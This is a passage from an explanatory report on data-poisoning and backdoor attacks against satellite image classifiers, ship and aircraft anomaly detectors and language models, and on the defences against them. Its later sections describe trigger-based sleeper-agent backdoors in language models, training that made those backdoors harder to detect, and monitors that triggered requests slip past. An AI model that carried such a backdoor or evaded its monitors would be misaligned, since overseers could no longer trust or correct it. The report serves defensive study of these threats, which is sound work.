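| Trigger | Clean accuracy, UC Merced | Attack success, UC Merced | Clean accuracy, AID | Attack success, AID |
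|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7% | – | 94.7% | – |
| White square | 83.7% | 45.1% | 93.1% | 93.6% |
| Warping | 82.7% | 21.3% | 76.8% | 23.9% |
| Faint average image | 92.2% | 73.3% | 91.7% | 96.2% |
| Faint slices | 93.8% | 88.8% | 93.6% | 97.6% |

Dräger and colleagues counted any wrong answer on an image with the trigger as a success, so their success rates include mistakes the network would have made anyway. With warping, the poisoned network got 17.3% of ordinary UC Merced images wrong and 21.3% of warped ones. On AID, it got 23.2% and 23.9% wrong. The warping trigger therefore had almost no effect, and the poison mostly made the network less accurate overall.

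The faint triggers worked, although the slices left visible horizontal bands. The wavelet transform mainly helped to hide the trigger. Blending the average image into the whole picture without wavelets had a success rate of 71.3% on UC Merced, nearly the same as with them, but made the picture blurrier.

Most outsiders could not poison 30% of a training set, and poisoning that much can be conspicuous. In one series of tests with a very faint trigger, raising the poison rate from 10% to 40% cut accuracy on clean UC Merced images from about 92% to about 63%.

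The team also attacked models that label every pixel, which map-makers use to distinguish roads, water and buildings. They used photographs of Vaihingen in Germany and satellite images of Zurich. With the faint average image as the trigger, one model, PSPNet, mislabelled 85% of pixels in the Vaihingen test images, compared with 15.5% for the white square. Even an unpoisoned model mislabels some pixels, so the white square may have had hardly any effect. The faint trigger caused errors across the whole map, such as labelling water as railway. An analyst would notice these errors, so the attack would be a poor way to hide one building.

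### Images with thirteen bands

An ordinary photograph records red, green and blue light. Satellites often record more bands of light, including infrared ones that help distinguish crops or detect moisture. Islam and colleagues asked whether an attacker could exploit these extra bands. They used EuroSat, a set of about 27,000 images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite, each with 13 bands and labeled with one of ten classes of land use. They poisoned 10% of the training images in each class by adding a white square and changing the label to "river".

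When the square appeared in all 13 bands, the attack success rate was 100% for every size from 2 to 10 pixels across. Clean accuracy was 91% to 93%, compared with 93% for an unpoisoned model. In a second version, the square appeared only in the six bands that mattered most for recognising rivers, which were identified using software that shows which parts of an image influence a model's answer. The success rate was still at least 99%.

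These near-perfect results come from a set-up that favours the attacker. As in *BadNets*, Islam and colleagues assumed that the victim had hired a dishonest company to train the model. Someone who could only slip images into a public archive would have far less control over training.

They then tested eight published methods for finding or removing backdoors. With the trigger in all bands, four of the methods together found the backdoor in only 6 of 36 tests. Another, STRIP, worked for six of nine trigger sizes, but for only three when the trigger was in the six important bands. Many of these methods try to reconstruct the trigger, and their designers assumed it would appear in every band.

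The paper's abstract goes too far in claiming that no method could defend against the second version, since STRIP sometimes did. In another test, the researchers reconstructed the trigger and retrained the model to ignore it. When the trigger was in the important bands, this cut the attack success rate from 99% to 14% for the smallest trigger, but the rate stayed between 72% and 100% for the other eight sizes. When the trigger was in the seven less important bands, the rate fell to between 10% and 54%. Hiding the trigger in a few bands therefore helped the attacker only if those bands were important ones.

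The results also varied erratically, which suggests that chance played a large part. With the trigger in all bands, the success rate after this treatment was 100% for a square 3 pixels wide, 10% for 5 pixels and 77% for 6. Repeated runs would be needed to tell whether the square's size affected the success rate.

In *Detecting trojans in satellite imagery AI applications*, Vaidyanathan and Danet (2022) reported a better result, identifying backdoored land-use models with 89% accuracy. This still might not be enough for routine screening. If 10 of every 1,000 models have a backdoor and the method is right 89% of the time for both backdoored and clean models, it would flag about 118 models, of which only about 9 would be backdoored.

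### Making an object disappear

All these attacks change the label of a whole picture or map. A EuroSat image is 64 pixels wide, and each pixel covers 10 metres in the sharpest bands, so the classifier gives one label to an area 640 metres across. Making the classifier label an industrial estate as a river wouldn't hide a ship or a tank from software built to detect them.

That software is an object detector, which draws a box around each object it finds and labels it. *AutoDetect* (2025), a study of military object detectors, points out that attacks on classifiers don't carry over directly, because a detector has to locate objects as well as label them. *AutoDetect* also argues that an attacker would want a backdoor that makes the detector miss only tanks with a certain patch on them. The simplest plan would be to make it miss every tank, but anyone who tested it properly would notice.

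An attacker could add the patch to some of the tanks in the training images and delete the boxes around those tanks, so that the detector learns to treat a tank with the patch as background. Researchers call this an object disappearing attack. *BadDet+* (2026) tested existing attacks of this type and found that they sometimes failed even when much more of the training data was poisoned. The researchers concluded that poisoned data alone weren't enough and proposed a stronger attack. If they're right, an outsider who can only plant data would have trouble making objects vanish reliably.

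The attacker also has to get the trigger into the picture when the detector is in use. In UC Merced images, a white square 25 pixels wide covers 7.5 metres on the ground, so an attacker could lay out a sheet of that size. But the experiment always put the square in the corner of the image, and a person on the ground can't choose where the edges of a satellite image will fall. Dräger's faint trigger covers the whole scene, so the attacker would have to edit the file after the satellite had taken the picture.

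The 13-band trigger is even less practical on the ground. One of the six important bands in the EuroSat experiment was the cirrus band, which satellites use to find high cloud. Water vapour absorbs most light of that wavelength before it reaches the satellite from the ground, so a painted square would barely show up in that band. An attacker who can edit the satellite's files may not need a backdoor, since it might be simpler to paint over the ship in the image. Other researchers have tested triggers for overhead images that someone could physically place in the scene, which is more relevant to anyone trying to hide.

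### When a false position becomes a false label

Spoofing can poison training data if developers use broadcast positions to label it. Suppose engineers want to find ships in radar images, where ships show up as bright spots even at night or through cloud. Labelling thousands of images by hand is slow, so the engineers use AIS. For each image, their software looks up which ships were broadcasting nearby when it was taken, labels their broadcast positions "ship" and treats everything else as sea.

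A tanker broadcasts a position 30 kilometres from its true one. The software, relying on that position, labels an empty patch of water in the satellite image as a ship and the tanker itself as sea. These two false labels affect the detector only once engineers train it on the image.

The label on the empty water does little harm, because the patch looks like millions of others that the software labelled correctly. The unlabelled hull can matter much more. Suppose a share $q$ of the hulls of one type have no label, and let $p$ be the probability that the detector assigns to "ship" when it sees one. The average loss on these hulls is

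$$-(1-q)\log p - q\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest when $p = 1 - q$.

Suppose the training images contain 10,000 ships, 100 of which broadcast false positions. If these 100 ships are spread evenly over all types, $q$ is 1% for each type. The detector then gives each hull a 99% chance of being a ship, so the false positions have almost no effect. But if 30 of them are tankers of an unusual type that appears only 40 times, $q$ is 75% for that type, and the detector gives such a tanker only a 25% chance of being a ship. With an alarm threshold of 50%, it would miss every tanker of that type, although the 30 false positions involve only 0.3% of the ships.

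This works only if the detector can distinguish the unusual tankers from other ships. In a low-resolution image where all large hulls look alike, the correct labels on other ships would outweigh the tankers' missing labels. If the attack does work, the tankers no longer need to broadcast a false position, because the detector would overlook them even with AIS switched off.

Falsifying a tanker's position is data poisoning if the owners do it to spoil the detector's training labels. A captain who does it only to avoid the coastguard damages the detector by accident, although the engineers would see the same training set in both cases.

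Developers of ship detectors have good reasons to clean the labels even if every captain is honest. A ship travelling at 15 knots covers about 460 metres in a minute, so a slightly out-of-date position can miss the hull. Some vessels carry no AIS or turn it off, and a detector meant to find these "dark" ships would be useless if they were all labelled as sea in its training data. xView3-SAR, a public set of radar images released in 2022 to help find illegal fishing, combined automatic matching with labelling by human analysts. An analyst looking at the tanker example would see a label on empty water and an unlabelled bright spot.

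The engineers could also clean up much of this automatically. They could remove the false ship by accepting a label only where the radar shows an echo. If they also left unmatched echoes out of training instead of labeling them as sea, the 30 hidden tankers would be excluded too. The detector would then learn from the ten correctly labeled tankers. It would still have too few examples of that type, so the attacker would have achieved a mild form of poisoning by deletion.

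Brewer's work on roads depended on GPS for its labels. Thirty trained users drove around Virginia with a phone app that recorded vibration and GPS coordinates. Software cut out the overhead image at those coordinates and labelled the road as high, middle or low quality by how much the phone had shaken. If a phone had recorded a false position, the software would have labelled the wrong road. Only 712 of the 53,686 images showed low-quality roads, so a few hundred false labels could have badly distorted that class. Brewer reports no such tampering, and recruiting trained users made it less likely.

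### Detectors of false aircraft positions

Air traffic systems can use machine learning to catch false ADS-B messages, commonly with an anomaly detector trained on recordings of past flights. Hershkovitz warns that poisoned recordings could make such a detector miss false messages, and cites a 2024 paper by Peng Luo and colleagues that presents poisoning attacks, called ADS-Bpois, on this type of detector.

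A much simpler detector than the ones attacked shows how poisoned recordings could have this effect. Suppose it predicts each aircraft's next position from the earlier ones and measures the distance between the predicted and reported positions. Its designers set the alarm at three standard deviations above the average distance in the training recordings. If the average is 100 metres and the standard deviation is 30, the alarm goes off at 190 metres.

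An attacker now gets false flights into 5% of the recordings. Every position reported in those flights is 500 metres from the predicted one. The average error rises to 120 metres and the standard deviation to about 92, which raises the alarm threshold to about 396 metres. A false position 300 metres out would have set off the original alarm but now passes as normal. The attack in *Antidote* was similar, using extra network traffic to change what the detector treated as normal.

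The attacker could get false flights into the recordings by broadcasting fake ADS-B messages, which a receiver would store along with the real ones. Anyone who can upload to the archive or alter it could add false flights without broadcasting. Developers can reduce both risks by comparing recordings from several receivers. If an aircraft really flew over a city, every working receiver in range should have picked up its signal, at a time that fits the claimed position.

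### Threat models for space systems

The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that does research for the US government's space programmes, maintains a catalogue of attacks on spacecraft called SPARTA. An entry under its *Modify On-Board Values* (2022) describes how an attacker could poison a model on a satellite. Engineers on the ground might train the model on science archives, simulated scenes or records of the spacecraft's own temperatures and voltages. An attacker who corrupts any of these doesn't have to break into the satellite, because the operator sends up the poisoned model as a routine update. Checking that the update came from the operator therefore wouldn't reveal the attack.

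According to the entry, a trigger in an image, a radio signal or the spacecraft's own measurements could then make the model misclassify something, overlook it or raise a false alarm. The recommended countermeasures include checking data for anomalies before training, restricting who can change it, and keeping trusted copies of old datasets and models.

A second entry, under the Aerospace Corporation's *On-Board Values Obfuscation* (2022), comes closest to the popular idea of hackers who corrupt a satellite system to avoid detection. The attacker poisons the training data of a model that monitors a spacecraft's commands and measurements for signs of an intruder, so that the model classifies the intruder's behaviour as normal. The entry's title uses "evasion" in the everyday sense of avoiding detection, but the attack is data poisoning rather than an evasion attack.

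SPARTA gives each entry three risk scores, marked high, medium and low. The scores are 18, 15 and 11 for hiding an intruder, and 14, 9 and 9 for poisoning in general. The Aerospace Corporation calls them "notional", so they are judgements of risk rather than counts of attacks. Neither entry cites an incident.

In 2021, the security company F-Secure described how an attacker could poison a model that counts cars in satellite images of a shop's car park. Investors can use these counts to estimate the shop's sales, and a competitor might want to spoil them. The attack doesn't require changing any labels. Developers often shrink large images before training, and some shrinking methods ignore most of the pixels. In F-Secure's example, the image shrinks from 2,048 pixels across to 256. If the method keeps one pixel from each 8-by-8 block, an attacker can control the whole small image by altering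 about 1.6% of the original pixels.

A person labelling the full-size picture sees a full car park and marks every car. The model trains on a small version in which the car park looks half empty, so many of the marks fall on bare tarmac. The same trick would be an evasion attack if the competitor used it on an image that a trained model was about to analyse. Developers can block it by shrinking images with a method that averages all the pixels, or by enlarging the small image and comparing it with the original. F-Secure describes its attacks as theoretical.

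### Evidence from the field

There is no confirmed public case of anyone using poisoned training data to hide from a satellite or location system. The two incidents of poisoned training data in MITRE's catalogue, Tay and VirusTotal, don't involve satellites. Neither do the four prominent cases in Hershkovitz's memorandum, although the memorandum lists satellite images and ADS-B as possible targets.

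Analysts can check a satellite classifier's output by looking at the image themselves, and often by comparing it with one from a different satellite or with radar. Hershkovitz therefore goes too far in arguing that such an attack could go unnoticed for months because human observers and other sensors can't check what the classifier reports. But analysts can't check every image, which is why they use classifiers, so a backdoor that hid a few objects might well escape notice for a long time. A classifier that regularly mislabelled things would be much easier to catch.

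An advantage of spoofing for a smuggler is that it works immediately. To poison a ship detector, the smuggler would have to plant enough false labels, hope they survive data cleaning, and wait for someone to retrain the model. A state that wanted to hide the same type of ship or aircraft for years would have more reason to try poisoning, and might regard it as a lawful form of military deception.

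## Finding and removing poison

Developers can look for poison in the data, train in a way that limits its effect, or examine and repair the finished model. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences by these stages. Screening requires access to the training data, while repair usually requires the model's parameters and a small set of clean data. A company that downloads a finished model can't screen the data or change the training, so it has to rely on testing and repair.

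### Provenance and hashes

A developer can create a provenance record by storing a cryptographic hash of every file on arrival and logging each later change. Before training, software recomputes the hashes and stops if any don't match. A digital signature also proves who released a file, because only the holder of a secret key could have produced the signature.

Hashes and signatures protect data only if the data were clean when first recorded. They can stop an intruder who edits stored examples, or the buyer of an expired domain who swaps a picture. They don't help if an attacker posted a comment before the crawler arrived, because the hash is then made from the poisoned page. An insider with a signing key can also sign poisoned data, though the log would show whose key it was.

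*AI Data Security* (2025) is joint guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and foreign partners, announced in CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025). It is mainly for organisations that use AI, such as federal agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. It recommends a signed log that users can add to but not alter, hashes, digital signatures, encryption, limits on who can change data, and regular risk assessments. It also advises organisations to screen data for anomalies before every round of training and to ask suppliers to certify that their datasets and models contain no known compromised data, though a supplier could truthfully certify this without ever having checked for poison.

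Some of the advice conflicts with the experiments. The NSA and its partners suggest adding clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned examples. That should help against false claims, because true ones can contradict them. But Souly and colleagues needed about as many poisoned examples to plant a backdoor among 100,000 clean ones as among 1,000. The guidance also treats abrupt changes in a system's behaviour as more likely to be signs of an attack than gradual ones. In *Antidote*, the attacker increased the poison slowly because a sudden change would be easier to notice.

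Web crawls have no trusted original to hash, and the agencies' guidance describes filtering them as "a best-effort endeavor". The agencies suggest trusting an item, such as a picture and its caption, only if it appears on many different websites. This would stop someone who controls one site, but might not stop the Pravda network, which has about 150. The agencies advise organisations that can't check web-crawled data not to use it for now.

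### Screening for outliers

Screening removes examples that look different from the rest. In the threshold detector, an engineer could discard any example more than 3 points from the average of its class. If an attacker adds one item that scores 9 and labels it benign, the benign average rises to 3. The item is 6 points from that average, so the screen removes it and the threshold returns to 5.

This works if poison is rare and looks unusual. Suppose the attacker instead adds three correctly labelled benign items that score 7. The benign average is now 4, so each poisoned item is exactly 3 points away and the screen keeps it. The genuine item that scores 0 is 4 points away, so the screen discards it. The threshold ends up at 6.9, compared with 6.5 without screening.

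Text filters may miss poison that is designed to look like ordinary text. *Winter Soldier* (2025) tested an unusual pretraining poison that teaches a model a secret response to a secret prompt, neither of which appears in the training data. Searching the data for the prompt would find nothing. But an off-the-shelf quality classifier from Nvidia rated every poisoned text as low quality, so a routine filter would have removed them all. The researchers hadn't tried to disguise the texts, and they warn that later versions could be harder to spot.

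Screening did much worse against poison written to look normal. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 ordinary ones from a dataset of mathematics problems, then ran three anomaly detectors that each flagged the most suspicious 2%. Most configurations found no poison. The best had an F1 score of 0.378, which implies that it found a little over a third of the poisoned examples, since it flagged about as many examples as were poisoned.

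Removing duplicates doesn't necessarily help either. Graf and colleagues added a filter for duplicate documents to their simulation of poisoned web comments, and just as many comments survived. The filter compared whole documents, and a comment is only a small part of a page.

### Medians and other robust statistics

An engineer who can't find the poison can still train in a way that limits the effect of a few bad examples. Statisticians call such methods robust. One of the simplest is to replace an average with a median, the middle value of a sorted list.

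The threshold detector's clean benign scores are 0, 1 and 2, and its hostile ones are 8, 9 and 10. The medians are 1 and 9, the same as the means, so the threshold is still 5. If the attacker adds an item that scores 9 and labels it benign, the benign median rises to 1.5 and the threshold to (1.5 + 9)/2 = 5.25. Further copies of the item have these effects:

| Poisoned items | Threshold with means | Threshold with medians |
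|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 6 | 5.25 |
| 2 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7.25 |

One poisoned item could move the mean as far as the attacker liked, but it would move the median by the same amount even if it scored 9,000. Three poisoned items, however, make up half of the benign class. The two middle values are then 2 and 9, so the median no longer provides this protection.

The median resists poisoning only if most examples in every class are clean, not just most of the dataset as a whole. An attacker can therefore target a class with few examples, as with the unusual tankers. Robust methods can also discard useful information, since a rare but genuine example has as little influence on the median as a poisoned one.

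Models with many features need more elaborate methods. If poison shifts the median of each of 10,000 features by 0.1, the centre of the class moves by $\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.1^2} = 10$. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) cites robust methods from 2016 onwards with guarantees for such data, including one for training classifiers. These methods make assumptions about how the clean data are distributed. They also typically guarantee the model's average accuracy, which gives little protection against a targeted attack.

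### Training separate models and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi's own method gives a guarantee for each input. It hashes each training example to assign the example to one of $k$ partitions, then trains a separate model on each partition. All $k$ models vote on the class of a new input. A poisoned example lands in only one partition, so it can change only one vote.

Suppose 50 malware detectors vote on a file, and 34 call it harmful and 16 harmless. Each poisoned example can switch at most one vote, which narrows the gap by two. After eight, the vote would be at worst 26 to 24, and the verdict would stand. If the winner has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the number of changes to the training set that can't alter the verdict is

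$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. (If the rule for ties favours the runner-up, subtract one vote from the gap first.) A change means adding or removing an example. Altering an existing one counts as two, because the new version may land in a different partition.

The guarantee doesn't depend on what the poison looks like, and it covers triggers and clean-label attacks alike. Its one assumption is that the number of changes is small. Levine and Feizi measured how many changes the method could provably tolerate while still classifying at least half of the test images correctly:

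| Training set | Partitions | Changes tolerated | Accuracy without poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 20 | 89.2% |
| 50,000 small photographs | 50 | 9 | 70.2% |
| 50,000 small photographs | 250 | 5 | 55.7% |

More partitions allow a larger guarantee, but leave each model with less training data. For the photographs, going from 50 partitions to 250 made both the accuracy and the guarantee worse. Nine changes are also very few, since poisoning 1% of the photographs would mean altering 500. But the figures are lower bounds, and a real attack might need many more altered examples than the guarantee covers.

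The method does much better if the attacker can only flip labels. Each model can then learn first from all the images without their labels, and then from the labels in its own partition. With 1,000 partitions, this version tolerated 392 flipped labels on the photographs with an accuracy of 89.0%. The guarantee doesn't hold if the attacker can add or alter images.

Having several networks vote needn't make training slower. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, made each network narrower as the number of networks grew. On a low-resolution version of ImageNet, 16 small networks took 2.9 hours to train in total, compared with 5.3 hours for one large network. However, the small networks took 119 seconds to classify 50,000 images, compared with 15 seconds for the large one. A vote among 16 networks can also never tolerate more than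 eight changes to the training set, which contains 1.28 million images.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extended the method by cutting the data into smaller pieces and giving each piece to several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on what any defence can guarantee, which may rule out much larger gains. If the conjecture is right, voting already comes within a constant factor of that limit, provided the models learn from as few examples as possible.

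Protecting a language model by voting would require training far too many separate models. In one test, 250 documents were enough to plant a gibberish backdoor. To guarantee an output against that many, a developer would need at least 500 models, even if they all agreed, and each would train on only a five-hundredth of the text.

### Searching for a trigger

Ordinary tests of a finished model miss a backdoor unless they happen to include the trigger. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), for example, a certain phrase makes small poisoned models agree with any answer the user suggests. Without the phrase, they are right about 88% of the time, the same as before the poisoning. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 33 trillion three-token phrases, so trying them all at a million a second would take about a year.

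To find a trigger in an image classifier, software can search, for each class, for the smallest change that makes the classifier assign any picture to that class. If a tiny square is enough for "speed limit" while every other class needs a large change, the square is probably a trigger. This search relies on the trigger being small and the list of classes being short. Triggers hidden in a few bands of a satellite image often defeated such methods, and a language model has far too many possible outputs to check one by one.

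*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to shorten the search for a backdoor's trigger in a language model. Models memorise some of their training data, and the team at Microsoft noticed that backdoored ones were especially prone to repeating poisoned examples. Their scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and collects 510 continuations under different settings. It then looks for strings that recur, because one of them may be the trigger.

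The scanner adds each candidate trigger to ordinary prompts and looks for three signs that it is real. The model gives a real trigger little weight when processing the rest of the prompt, the model's output becomes more predictable, and that output differs sharply from what it would have written without the trigger. The scanner doesn't need to know the trigger or the planted behaviour in advance, and it doesn't train any models.

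According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner identified 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also reconstructed working triggers for most of six models that had learned to write insecure code. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* reports that the scanner outperformed two earlier ones, one of which needed to know the planted behaviour. These are good results, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged 10% of clean models would still raise no false alarms on a set of 13 about a quarter of the time.

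The method also relies on the model having memorised the poison. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the attacker planted the backdoor through fine-tuning, where poisoned examples can make up much of a small dataset. A model trained on 250 poisoned documents among hundreds of millions of others might not repeat them as readily, and nobody has published a test of this.

A backdoor is easier to find if strings similar to its trigger also activate it. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, so a scanner doesn't have to recover the whole string. But Souly and colleagues found that a little clean training made their backdoor ignore strings that resembled the trigger. An attacker could also deliberately train the model to ignore them.

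Some backdoors respond to something other than a single fixed string. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) studies backdoors that respond to who is speaking, and cites others that respond to several short strings scattered through a conversation, or to the model being fine-tuned. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Even though they assumed that the investigator already knew the planted behaviour, their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

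A detection method can help an investigator even if it doesn't find the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a method on a model with a trigger related to deployment. The method ranked a group of phrases about deployment first. None of them activated the backdoor, but an investigator who saw them would know roughly where to look.

### Looking at activations

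A developer who still has the training data can check whether the model treats some examples in a class differently from the rest. Bryant Chen and colleagues proposed this method, called activation clustering, in 2018. Activations are the numbers that a network's internal neurons produce for a given input. In the *BadNets* experiment, the class "speed limit" contained real speed-limit signs and stop signs with a yellow square. The network gives both the same label, but it recognises the real ones by their lettering and the others by the square, so their activations differ. Software sorts each class's activations into two groups, and an unusually small or distinct group suggests poison.

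This assumes that there are enough poisoned examples to form a group and that their activations differ from those of clean examples. A clean-label attack can break the second assumption, because a poisoned picture of a dog may produce much the same activations as other pictures of dogs. A class with natural subgroups, such as old and new designs of a sign, could also cause a false alarm.

With language models, researchers more often train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations as it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that almost perfectly distinguished prompts containing a backdoor trigger from ordinary ones. Researchers had built these probes from general contrasts that didn't include the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such a method needs prompts that activate the backdoor, which a defender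 doesn't normally have. This is a serious problem for someone inspecting a model before release, but it matters less for monitoring a system in use, because the attacker eventually has to supply the trigger.

A monitor can also miss a backdoor by looking for the wrong feature. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined a model with 8 billion parameters and a backdoor, planted in pretraining, that makes it switch from English to French after a Latin phrase. Probes for language classified the activations as English until late in the model's layers, although the signal from the trigger was already present in another form. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that adding a trigger to a harmful request made its activations resemble those of a harmless one. A monitor trained to spot harmful requests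 could therefore miss those that contain the trigger.

Finding the activations that respond to a trigger doesn't necessarily disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) broke down the activations of two models into simpler features and used them to distinguish triggered prompts from others almost without error. Some of the features that detected the trigger didn't control what the model did next, but removing certain other features suppressed the planted behaviour.

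### Further training on clean data

The obvious way to repair a poisoned model is to keep training it on clean data, and this works well when the poison has lowered the model's overall accuracy. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024), 1,250 poisoned photographs in a training set of 50,000 cut an image classifier's accuracy to 69.6%. Further training on the clean photographs, for a tenth of the original training time, raised it to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for a model retrained without the poison.

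The same treatment usually failed against targeted attacks. As with the yellow square, clean data do little to counteract a trigger they don't contain. Training against the planted behaviour works better, as Souly and colleagues found with the switch to German, but only if the developer has thought of that behaviour.

In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues found that training that tries to provoke bad behaviour and then correct it made the backdoors they had planted harder to detect. A later technique perturbs the model's activations instead of its prompts. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that this technique improved backdoor removal in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger.

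### Unlearning

If a developer has identified the poisoned examples, the surest remedy is to delete them and retrain the model from scratch, but this is extremely expensive for a large model. Unlearning methods try to get the same result by adjusting the existing model. Some reverse the updates that the poisoned examples caused, some reset and retrain the last few layers, and others weaken the parameters that matter most for the poisoned examples.

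In a 2025 conference paper, Pawelczyk and colleagues tested eight such methods under generous conditions. They gave each method a full list of the poisoned examples and a tenth of the original computing time. They ran the tests on an image classifier and on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 that they had fine-tuned to judge film reviews. The attacks included gradient matching and a backdoor triggered by a word.

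No method matched retraining against every attack. One method, which reversed updates, worked well against targeted poison in the image classifier but not in GPT-2. Against poison meant to cause general damage, it reduced the image classifier's accuracy to 10%, the level expected from random guessing among ten classes.

Standard tests had made unlearning methods look better than they were. These tests measure whether an outsider can tell that an example was in the training data. Pawelczyk and colleagues devised a more sensitive test. They added random noise to some training images, recorded it, and checked whether the model's responses to those images still correlated with the noise after unlearning. A correlation meant that the images still had some influence on the model, and the researchers found one for methods that had passed standard tests.

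They offer two explanations, which they checked on much simpler models. Poisoned examples moved the parameters further than the same number of clean ones, so undoing their effect takes more training. The poisoned examples also moved the parameters at right angles to the direction in which clean examples move them, so training on clean data can't reverse the shift. *MUBox* (2025) likewise found that success varied greatly with the type of attack. One method that worked with 2,500 flipped labels could no longer maintain the model's accuracy with 5,000.

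Developers seldom have a complete list of the poisoned examples. When they don't, even retraining without the known examples fails. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* corrupted 1% of a training set and found that removing 80% of the corrupted examples before retraining wasn't enough. If an attacker plants 500 examples and the developer finds and removes 400, the remaining 100 can restore the backdoor during retraining.

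When only some of the poisoned examples have been found, adjusting the model can work better than retraining it. One method that weakens selected parameters removed a simple *BadNets* backdoor when given only 10% of the poisoned examples. Those examples showed which parameters responded to the trigger, and the rest of the poison relied on the same ones. Schoepf and Foster (2024) refined this method in *Potion* and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. The result is promising for fixed triggers, but it may not carry over to poison that has no such shared pattern.

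Attackers can also exploit unlearning. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes users who submit data chosen to make unlearning slow and computationally intensive when they later ask for its deletion. Attackers could also submit poison together with examples that cancel its effect, then request the deletion of those examples so that the poison takes effect. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) covers attacks of this kind.

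### What works at web scale

A developer who trains on the open web can't read all the text and has no clean original to compare it with. Developers also can't afford to train the largest models repeatedly, which rules out voting among hundreds of models and makes retraining a last resort. Hashes take little compute even for very large datasets, but they protect only data that has already been collected.

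Automatic filters also scale well. False alarms cost little, since a developer can discard millions of innocent pages and still have plenty. The difficulty is that a filter has to catch nearly everything. If an attacker needs $n$ documents in the training set and the filter catches a share $r$ of them, the attacker must get

$$\frac{n}{1-r}$$

documents as far as the filter. For 250 documents, a filter that catches 90% raises the number to 2,500, and one that catches 99% raises it to 25,000. That could stop someone who edits Wikipedia by hand. It would be a smaller obstacle for someone who posts comments with software or owns a website.

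The computation needed to scan a finished model doesn't depend on how much text it learned from, so trigger searches are practical too. They are worth running on any downloaded model, alongside the malware scans that Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends for the model's files. But a clean result means only that the scanner found no fixed trigger of the kind it looks for. For backdoors that unlock harmful answers, post-training against those answers is a better-supported remedy than unlearning.

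None of these methods deals well with false claims in fluent prose. A fabricated article about a vaccine has no trigger to find, and a quality filter may rate it highly. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting the text doesn't solve the problem either. Developers can restrict a medical model to sources they trust, but a general model needs far more text than anyone can vouch for.

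## When poisoning is defensive

Suppose an illustrator alters the pictures on their own website so that an image generator trained on them draws a cat when asked for a dog. This fits the standard definition of data poisoning, just as the spammers' false reports to Gmail do, because the illustrator plants misleading examples on purpose and the developer unknowingly trains on them. People who call it self-defence base that on facts other than the technique, such as who owns the pictures and whether the developer had permission to use them.

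### Glaze and Nightshade

A text-to-image model learns from captioned pictures. Its feature extractor turns each picture into a list of numbers, called features, and another part of the model learns to predict those features from the caption. When a user types a request, the model predicts features from it and decodes them into a new picture.

People soon used such models to copy living artists. According to Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023), in *Glaze*, an imitator could take a free model, train it further on as few as 20 works by one artist, and in under 20 minutes have a program that drew anything in that artist's style. The same group at the University of Chicago built two tools in response. Both search for a small change $\delta$ to the artist's picture $x$ that brings its features close to those of another picture $z$:

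$$\min_{\delta}\; \|F(x+\delta) - F(z)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{visible change} \le p$$

Here $F$ is the feature extractor, and $p$ limits how much a person would notice. This method applies the feature collision from clean-label attacks to pictures with captions.

In Glaze, $z$ is a version of the picture in a different style. A charcoal portrait might get the features of an oil painting, so a model trained on many such portraits learns the wrong style for that artist. In Nightshade, $z$ shows a different subject. *New Nightshade Tool Makes Art into Poison for Generative AI Image Engines* (2024) gives the developers' example of a picture of a cow in a green field, which looks almost unchanged to a person but might look to a model like a leather purse lying in the grass.

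Glaze protects individual artists from imitators. Nightshade targets companies that scrape pictures from the web to train their main models. TechSpot's *Nightshade, a free tool to poison AI data scraping, is now available* describes it as an offensive tool that works best when artists use it as a group.

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) argues that a model trained on billions of pictures is easier to poison than researchers had assumed, because few of those pictures show any particular thing. In one dataset of about 600 million pictures, over 92% of concepts each appeared with less than 0.04% of them, or 240,000. About 100 poisoned pictures were enough to make the researchers' own copy of Stable Diffusion XL, a well-known image model, draw the wrong thing. Poison aimed at "dog" also affected related words such as "puppy".

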